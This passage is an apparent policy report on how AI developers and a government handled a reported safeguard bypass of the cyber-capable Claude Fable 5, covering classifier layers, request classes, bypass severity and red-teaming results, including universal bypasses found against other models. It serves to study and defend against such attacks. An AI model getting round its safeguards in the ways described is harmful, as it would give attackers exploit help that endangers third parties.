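# Patch, restrict or withdraw: release decisions after a safeguard bypass on a cyber-capable AI model

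## What is a safeguard bypass, and what can be done about one after release?

A safeguard bypass, usually called a "jailbreak", is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its developer's protections. Bypasses matter most on cyber-capable models, which can find or exploit software flaws well enough to help a serious attacker. AI companies now sell such models to the public with safeguards, and outsiders keep finding bypasses. When someone reports one, the developer has to decide what to do about a product already in wide use, though sometimes a government decides instead.

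The best-documented public case is Claude Fable 5. The American company Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, took it offline three days later under a government order prompted by a reported bypass, and restored it on 1 July. Much of what the public knows about such safeguards comes from the detailed documents Anthropic published around that episode, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in defending its product.

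The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the frameworks developers commonly use to release models with dangerous skills behind safeguards. A developer names the risks it worries about, sets a capability threshold for each, and tests its models against the thresholds. It adds safeguards once a model crosses a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. Every member of the Forum, an industry body, has published such a framework, and all of the frameworks list advanced cyber threats. A bypass therefore casts doubt on the safeguards that justified releasing the model.

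### Why developers keep the dangerous skill

Cyber skills are dual use, meaning that the same skill serves attack and defence. Building a model that knows nothing about breaking into computers, instead of relying on safeguards, would therefore also make it less useful for defence. For example, the maintainer of a program might ask a model to read the code and list any flaws that would let an intruder in, so that she can repair them. A thief can make the same request about the same code, word for word, and use the list to plan a break-in.

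Exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a flaw, are also useful for both defense and attack. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos, the model underneath Fable 5, needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A defender can run such an exploit to check whether her own machines are still exposed, while an attacker can use it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

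Removing the skill would also hurt defenders. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an engineer at Mozilla describes a year of hardening the Firefox browser with successive Claude models, each round leaving fewer and subtler bugs to find. Anthropic relies on a long-standing view in the security community that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. That seems right for people who report what they find, but it doesn't cover someone who keeps a flaw secret.

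### The layers of protection

No single safeguard holds on its own, so developers stack several, an approach called defence in depth.

At the innermost layer, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a British government description that lists "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, alongside refusal training. Either way, the protection is a learned tendency that an unusual prompt can sometimes get around.

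Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests and outputs during the conversation and block those that look dangerous. A prompt that gets past the model's own training still has to get past the classifiers. They miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones (false positives).

Access controls apply to users rather than to text. The developer decides who may use each version of the model, and may ask an organisation to prove who it is and what it does before turning off any safeguard for it.

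The last layer is monitoring, in which staff and automated systems search stored traffic for patterns that no single request would show, such as an attack broken into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and its sister model for 30 days, including that of business customers. By November 2026, according to Help Net Security, it was testing a version of monitoring that runs on records held in the customer's own infrastructure, and was letting eligible customers go without stored records until they adopted it. In the meantime, monitoring presumably has little stored traffic from those customers to review.

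Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says its safeguards together aim to make bypasses either narrow in what they unlock or very expensive to produce, and then to catch successful attacks quickly. The company doubts that any developer can build a model nobody can bypass. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, found every system it tested open to some form of bypass. Developers can therefore expect bypasses to be discovered after launch, and they can tell little about how serious one is until someone works out what it unlocks.

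### The safety margin and the four classes of request

A classifier that separates safe requests from dangerous ones will misclassify some borderline requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets the classifier to block even probably harmless requests unless they look very clearly safe. The probably harmless requests it blocks make up the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but also blocks more requests from honest users. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model.

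Safeguards seem to disrupt legitimate work little on average but heavily in some areas. Anthropic said that at launch, at least one safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report on independent tests of the model, found that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. Anthropic was diverting most biology and chemistry requests at the time, which probably explains much of the drop. Cyber blocks are separate, but they too mostly affect people whose ordinary work resembles what the safeguards are meant to block.

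The margin can shrink again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retuned biology classifier that triggers on many fewer harmless requests. On the cyber side, Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, the November 2026 version, produced about 60% fewer blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, its classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or part of the old margin added little safety.

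In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not stop. It sorts requests into four classes.

| Class | Two examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems through their controls | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weak points | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
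| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; installing and managing software patches | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

A request falls in the prohibited class when it would help attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders regularly use some of the techniques in that class, such as evading antivirus software to test it. Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate depends on authorisation. Penetration testing is routine work, but it is a crime without the client's permission, and the text of a request seldom proves whether the tester has it.

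Finding flaws can be high or low risk. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but is content for it to find the rest. This rule is sensible, but awkward because it depends on what competitors' models can do. A request can move from high to low risk if another company releases a better model, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. Anyone judging a bypass also has to compare what it lets Fable 5 find with what other widely available models can find.

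### One model, two products

If a developer cannot tell from text who is asking, it can release two versions of the same model with different safeguards and restrict access to the less guarded one. Anthropic did this in June 2026. Fable 5 has the strong safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers chosen in collaboration with the US government. According to Axios, OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

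When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the user. This makes false positives less disruptive and a wide safety margin easier to accept, but false positives still have a downside. In the same report on independent tests, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of diversion.

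Anthropic has kept this design through several upgrades. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one model under two names, and organisations can now apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8.

An attacker who bypassed all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5. Bypassing one safeguard, for one kind of task, gives them only the improvement of Fable 5's answer over what they could already get from Opus 4.8 or a rival model. This improvement is the capability gain, and it is often much smaller than the word "jailbreak" suggests.

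### How much a bypass unlocks

Some bypasses work only on requests within the safety margin, which the classifier is set to block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these bypasses minor and says that every bypass of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June 2026 was of this kind, including the one that led to the shutdown.

A narrow harmful bypass gets the model to do one or a few things that the developer really meant to prevent. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker has to find another bypass for the next step of an attack. A narrow bypass can still be severe, for example if it lets the attacker use the model to discover an unknown and serious flaw in widely used software.

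A universal bypass opens a wide range of prohibited behaviour with a single technique. Developers fear this kind because it comes close to removing the safeguards altogether. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it restored the model, but they do occur elsewhere. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported a UK AISI test in which a universal bypass produced forbidden cyber content on every query tried.

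These kinds of bypass are not as distinct as their names suggest. A bypass that makes Fable 5 find software flaws is minor if other models find the same flaws and harmful if they do not, so two parties can classify the same demonstration differently. Severity scales are meant to make such disagreements more orderly. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the newest scale to the standard scores for software flaws.

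### Accept, patch, restrict, withdraw

A developer can accept a bypass by leaving the model and its safeguards unchanged. Anthropic openly accepts bypasses that get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, because the company publishes those instructions itself. Accepting a bypass that stays inside the safety margin is also defensible, since the margin is partly meant to absorb such bypasses.

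Patching means changing the safeguards so that the reported technique stops working while the model stays in service, usually by training a classifier on the new technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who work at independent AI safety organisations and criticise how companies handle reports, say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually produce a fix once they learn of a bypass. The drawback of a patch is more false positives. The classifier Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

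Restricting a model limits who may use it or what they may use it for. Limiting users requires verifying them, so a security firm can keep access that an anonymous account loses. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) shows how to limit functions instead. Anthropic's Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot prompt the model for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the worst risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model.

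Withdrawal ends access for everyone, temporarily or permanently, as happened to Fable 5 in June. It is the only response that stops bypasses nobody has reported yet. It also takes the model away from defenders and from the great majority of users, who never asked a cyber question.

Developers can combine these responses. A company might restrict a model for a week while it trains a patch. Government scrutiny might also lead a company to patch a minor bypass it could otherwise have accepted.

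### Why a bypass is unlike an ordinary software flaw

UK officials compare safeguard bypasses to software flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI think that paying outsiders to report bypasses could help, as disclosure programmes have helped ordinary software. But the comparison has limits that affect the choice of response.

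An ordinary software flaw is usually in identifiable code, and an engineer can remove it by correcting that code. A bypass has no faulty line to correct, so the developer shifts the classifier's statistical boundary instead, which is why Anthropic reports its fix as a percentage. A reworded version of the technique may still get past the new boundary. Shifting the boundary also often blocks legitimate work, which repairing ordinary code rarely does.

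A browser flaw endangers the people who use the browser, whereas the user of a safeguard bypass is the attacker, and the harm falls on third parties who may never have heard of the model and have no update to install. But because the developer runs the model on its own servers, a patch reaches every user as soon as it goes live, while makers of ordinary software have to wait for customers to update.

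### Models that nobody can recall

That advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. Classifiers, access controls and monitoring are part of the service around a model, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. The effects of refusal training are in the weights themselves, but further training can erode them.

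To patch an open-weight model, a developer publishes a better version and hopes people switch, but those who want the old version for an attack won't. To withdraw the model, the developer deletes the official download, but every existing copy still works. A developer with doubts about an open-weight model therefore has to act on them before release.

Some evidence suggests that open models are easier to attack even before anyone tampers with them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which 94.3% of prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks against an open Nvidia model, compared with 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These figures are only indirect evidence about safeguard bypasses by users, because prompt injection is a different attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

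How much this matters for closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. *Policy Pulse* summarises a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Using 285 hacking challenges, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The test covered only one model and one set of challenges, but if the gap is typical, withdrawing a closed model delays wide access to its level of cyber skill by less than a year. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time.

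## How did a reported bypass take Claude Fable 5 offline?

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from serving foreign nationals, because officials had heard that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic cut off every user within hours, which it could do because Fable 5 is a closed model. Amazon does not appear to have published the researchers' report. The public knows its contents mainly from Anthropic and an outside expert to whom Anthropic showed it, both of whom opposed the order.

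### A release into a strained relationship

Anthropic released the model on Tuesday 9 June. The company says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards in the weeks before, and that none of them found a universal bypass. The government apparently knew the release date. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had given notice several times and that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on such releases, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

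Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace part of the quarrel to a Pentagon contract. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon would not accept those exceptions. The administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut its models out of defence work.

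A second dispute was over access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. It also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, part of the government wanted to restrict these models before anyone had reported a bypass of Fable 5.

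### Pliny's claim

The first public claim came from Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for bypassing AI safeguards, who announced on X shortly after the launch that Fable 5 was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the evidence, which consisted of screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt.

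Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information available in public sources. Its spokesperson acknowledged that Pliny had got the model to continue past its refusals, which people can do with nearly all language models. But the company said the classifiers had stayed in place. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past them.

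Pliny counted any answer the model was supposed to refuse as a bypass, while Anthropic counted only answers that got past the core safeguards and gave real help with something like a serious cyberattack. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, a post on a widely read security blog, Schneier (2026) took the simpler view that someone had beaten the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

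The public evidence doesn't settle whether the reported bypass worked. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a screenshot doesn't reliably show which model answered, and only an expert can judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Anthropic's rebuttal relies on a review of traffic that outsiders cannot see.

Pliny's claim may still have added to the administration's alarm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says reports from Amazon and another researcher, whom it does not name, reportedly worried the administration. Anthropic mentions only the Amazon report in its chronology.

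### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and was among the first members of Project Glasswing. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of the launch, but it is unclear why. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

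Katie Moussouris gives the most detailed description of the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She founded the security company Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but it then helped with what she regards as an ordinary defensive request. The researchers turned its output into scripts for testing repairs through several manual steps.

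Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, saying that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris's "test scripts" and Anthropic's "demonstration" may well be the same thing. A script can test a repair by attempting the attack that the repair should stop, and the same script will succeed against a machine without the repair.

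In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known and left out the exploit code. The omission is awkward because exploit development is among the high-risk uses that Anthropic intends to block in Fable 5. The company still rates the finding as minor because, it says, much weaker models can write the same code.

### From a phone call to an order

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. The matter reached the government on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because attacks using it could endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about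 the cyber skills of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had bypassed the model. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential bypass. The other companies may have been passing on the same news, or officials may have had findings that Anthropic had never seen.

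White House officials asked the NSA to help review the matter. The agency answered that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to unnamed sources in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). That claim is far broader than anything in Anthropic's or Moussouris's description of the Amazon report. The NSA may have tested further or read the same results more pessimistically. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The NSA's part was therefore probably a quick consultation.

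On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. The government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", according to a source at Anthropic. Anthropic did not comply. President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

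Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after the deadline had passed. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

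### Why an order about foreign nationals reached everyone

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but he did not order it to shut the models down. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, a way under the export rules to tell a company that it needs a licence.

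US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Under the order, a Canadian programmer working in Texas counted as a foreign national, and so did Anthropic's own employees from abroad.

Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, but a location check only shows where a connection comes from. The company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic had vetted each organisation that used Mythos 5, but it presumably did not know every employee's citizenship. Each foreign user it failed to block might have put it in violation of the order. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover, and left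 its other models running.

It's unclear whether Lutnick expected a complete shutdown, but officials had spent the day asking Anthropic to take the models down, so it was close to what they wanted.

People who saw the letter describe its reasoning somewhat differently. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. All three accounts can be true if Lutnick named a general danger without explaining why this bypass made it urgent.

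### Could weaker models do the same?

After the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It says many less capable models could find the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same code as the single exploit demonstration. Besides those three, the tested models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four other Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Haiku is a small model, so its success suggests that the demonstration was easy. If the results hold, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no capability.

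Anthropic ran this test itself, while its most important product depended on the result. Its post gives no prompts, numbers of attempts or success rates. It also doesn't make clear whether all the models on the longer list found the flaws unaided, or whether some only wrote the exploit after being given the flaw's location.

No independent replication seems to have been published. The nearest thing is an open letter of 15 June, organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and signed by about 100 security professionals. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* their claim that GPT-5.5, recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi 2.7 can review code for flaws in a similar way. The signatories use such models at work, so their opinion carries some weight. But Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report, so they can't have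 checked its specific results. Press coverage of the model's return, such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, repeats Anthropic's figures without testing them.

Two other checks are relevant to whether weaker models can match Fable 5 once somebody bypasses its safeguards, but neither settles it. Amazon's researchers gave their code to both Opus and Fable 5, so their report may already compare the two, but Moussouris does not say how each model did. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but that finding only concerns how hard Fable 5 is to bypass.

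Even a perfect replication would cover only known and planted flaws, which researchers use because they can check the model's answers against them. An attacker would prefer to use the same technique on code whose flaws nobody has found yet, which is where a Mythos-class model is supposed to outperform the others. Haiku's ability to write one exploit is therefore little evidence of what Fable 5 could have found there. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but its post describes no trial on harder code.

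Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process. But the finding is less alarming because, according to Kahn, the bypass as Moussouris described it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful skill, which is chaining several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

### Three accounts of the same finding

The administration's fullest public account came in a post on X on 13 June by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises it on AI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarises the post. The table compares his account with Anthropic's two posts and Moussouris's article.

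| | Administration (Sacks) | Anthropic | Moussouris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the evidence | A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government | Verbal evidence from the government, and a report Anthropic believed to be the basis of the order | The report, which Anthropic gave her |
| What the finding was | A bypass of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber skills of Mythos | A potential narrow bypass (12 June); a borderline case involving routine defensive work (30 June) | No bypass; the model was doing useful defensive work |
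| What Anthropic should have done | Fixed the bypass or withdrawn the model; Amodei, its chief executive, refused | Kept the model in service, because a narrow finding does not justify a recall | Left the behaviour alone, because any fix would weaken the model for defenders |

Nobody in the table disputes that Amazon's researchers got the results they reported. The disagreement is over what those results mean.

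Moussouris goes further than Anthropic, and she goes too far on whether this was a bypass. Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request and then helped them with closely related work on the same code. They had bypassed a safeguard, even if Anthropic had set it in the wrong place. According to Axios, Anthropic's officials told the administration on 12 June that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in the safety systems. By the end of the month the company was itself calling it a bypass, though it maintained that the behaviour lay inside the safety margin.

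Moussouris's prediction about a fix was half right. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique, but it also produces more false positives. Moussouris held to her view after the model returned, complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders.

Her independence matters because she is the only outside expert known to have read the report and described it. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also has a long-standing position on the subject, having spent years helping to renegotiate an international export-control agreement whose broad wording had accidentally covered defensive security work. She sees the Fable 5 order as the same error. This does not cast doubt on her description of the experiment, but another expert might have judged its significance differently.

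Sacks's account has a different weakness. Amazon's credibility is a good reason to believe that its researchers got past a safeguard, but not proof that they reached the unrestricted skills of Mythos. The administration would need the NSA's evidence or findings from the other companies to show that, and it has published neither.

### What did officials ask Anthropic to do?

Both sides describe contact before the order arrived, and Anthropic left the models running until that evening. They differ over what officials wanted. According to Sacks, Amodei could either fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Herrera and Nolan report the same demand. The official who spoke to Axios mentioned only efforts to get Anthropic to pull the model, and the Anthropic source mentioned only the 90-minute deadline for taking both models down. These accounts may describe different calls on the same day.

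Anthropic could hardly have delivered a tested fix within the 90-minute deadline, since it announced its new classifier 18 days after the order. That left withdrawing the model or promising a fix. A promise might have been enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

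Sacks says that Amodei refused. In its statement that evening, Anthropic neither denied this nor mentioned any request made before the order. Nolan, drawing on Politico, reports that Amodei spent the calls arguing that the bypass was narrow, and that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. CNAS says more cautiously that Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". On this evidence, Amodei probably declined to take the models down voluntarily, but it is much less certain that he also declined to work on a fix.

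Anthropic's complaint that it had little information is only partly convincing. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave no details of the threat, and the company said that evening that it had received only verbal evidence. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and Anthropic's officials argued that same day that the finding was simple and that other models could match it. They seem to have known which finding was at issue, but they lacked the government's reason for thinking it dangerous.

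### Motives, and a claim about China

Politics may have influenced the decision. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. The outside evidence is equally consistent with a real security concern and a grudge, and officials may have had both.

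The most serious allegation has the least evidence behind it. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass that Amazon found. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish how officials came to suspect this or what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, and that Anthropic prohibits use of its products from within China. A determined group could get around that prohibition, so the reply doesn't disprove the suspicion. But if officials believed on 12 June that a foreign adversary was already using the bypass, it is hard to see why they would not have told the company they were asking to stop it.

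## How often are the safeguards on cyber-capable models bypassed?

Safeguard bypasses are too common for withdrawing a model after any bypass to be a workable rule. By the end of July 2026, testers had found at least a narrow bypass of GPT-5.5, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, so the rule would have taken all four offline. Universal bypasses are much harder to find on the best-defended models, though it is difficult to say how much harder because testers differ in skill and access and don't agree on what counts as universal.

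### 1,700 hours without a universal bypass

The best published result for defenders comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026), which describes a new classifier system developed at Anthropic. In every conversation, a probe, which is a detector that needs little computation, checks the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's replies. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

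Red-teamers attacked one set of safeguard classifiers for over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts, a figure that CNAS quotes. They found some narrower bypasses but no universal one. A universal bypass had to get answers to all eight test questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An earlier version of the classifiers was bypassed in a public trial in February 2025. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that 339 people attacked that version in more than 300,000 interactions and that the first breach took five days. Four of them eventually passed all eight levels, one with a universal bypass.

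The January result is only indirect evidence about cyber safeguards, because the eight questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legitimate requests on those subjects are much rarer than legitimate cyber requests, which probably helps explain how such a strict system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

### Six hours against GPT-5.5

In April 2026, UK AISI developed a universal bypass of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

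A universal bypass of GPT-5.5 led to updates but no export controls, while the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in Fable 5, which Anthropic calls narrow, led to a shutdown. CNAS describes the June order against Fable 5 as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model. A difference in capability may explain part of the difference in response, since UK AISI later found Mythos 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 on expert-level cyber tasks. But the capability gap can't have looked large in April, when GPT-5.5 matched the earlier Mythos Preview in UK AISI's attack tests.

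### The testing of Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on the day Fable 5 launched, has a much fuller record for that model. Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system, easy enough that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. If testers could not get Fable 5 to finish a task, the likely reason was therefore the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most testers worked from these tasks.

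| Tester | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal bypass; two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier bypass; about five more seeking a universal one | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal bypass |
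| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No bypass |
| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public bypass techniques, on single requests | No harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 |
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful requests; partial success on longer tasks |

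The largest number in the table comes from a public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5 itself. They had no programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges these limitations. Its own automated attacker could rewind and start again, as a real attacker could, and got further. Anthropic doubts that the remaining 5% points to a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual use.

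Trajectory Labs' result is more worrying than the bounty's, even though it also used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in, because a small firm exploited a real browser flaw in days, using a bypass it had developed against an earlier version. This is the kind of work the safeguards are meant to prevent. The firm also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search method that UK AISI developed in February 2026 and that CNAS credits with making bypasses much easier to discover. Against Fable-style safeguards, the method produced answers to some single requests and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal bypass.

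In a separate capability test, where nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, Anthropic had the model write exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. Anthropic doesn't report how far the model had got by then. 10a Labs likewise noticed that the classifiers detected an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared. This works well against long attacks, but it may leave an attacker with the early pieces.

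Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal bypass. A bypass in the first week after launch was therefore likely enough that the company needed a plan for it.

### Did UK AISI find a universal bypass of Fable 5?

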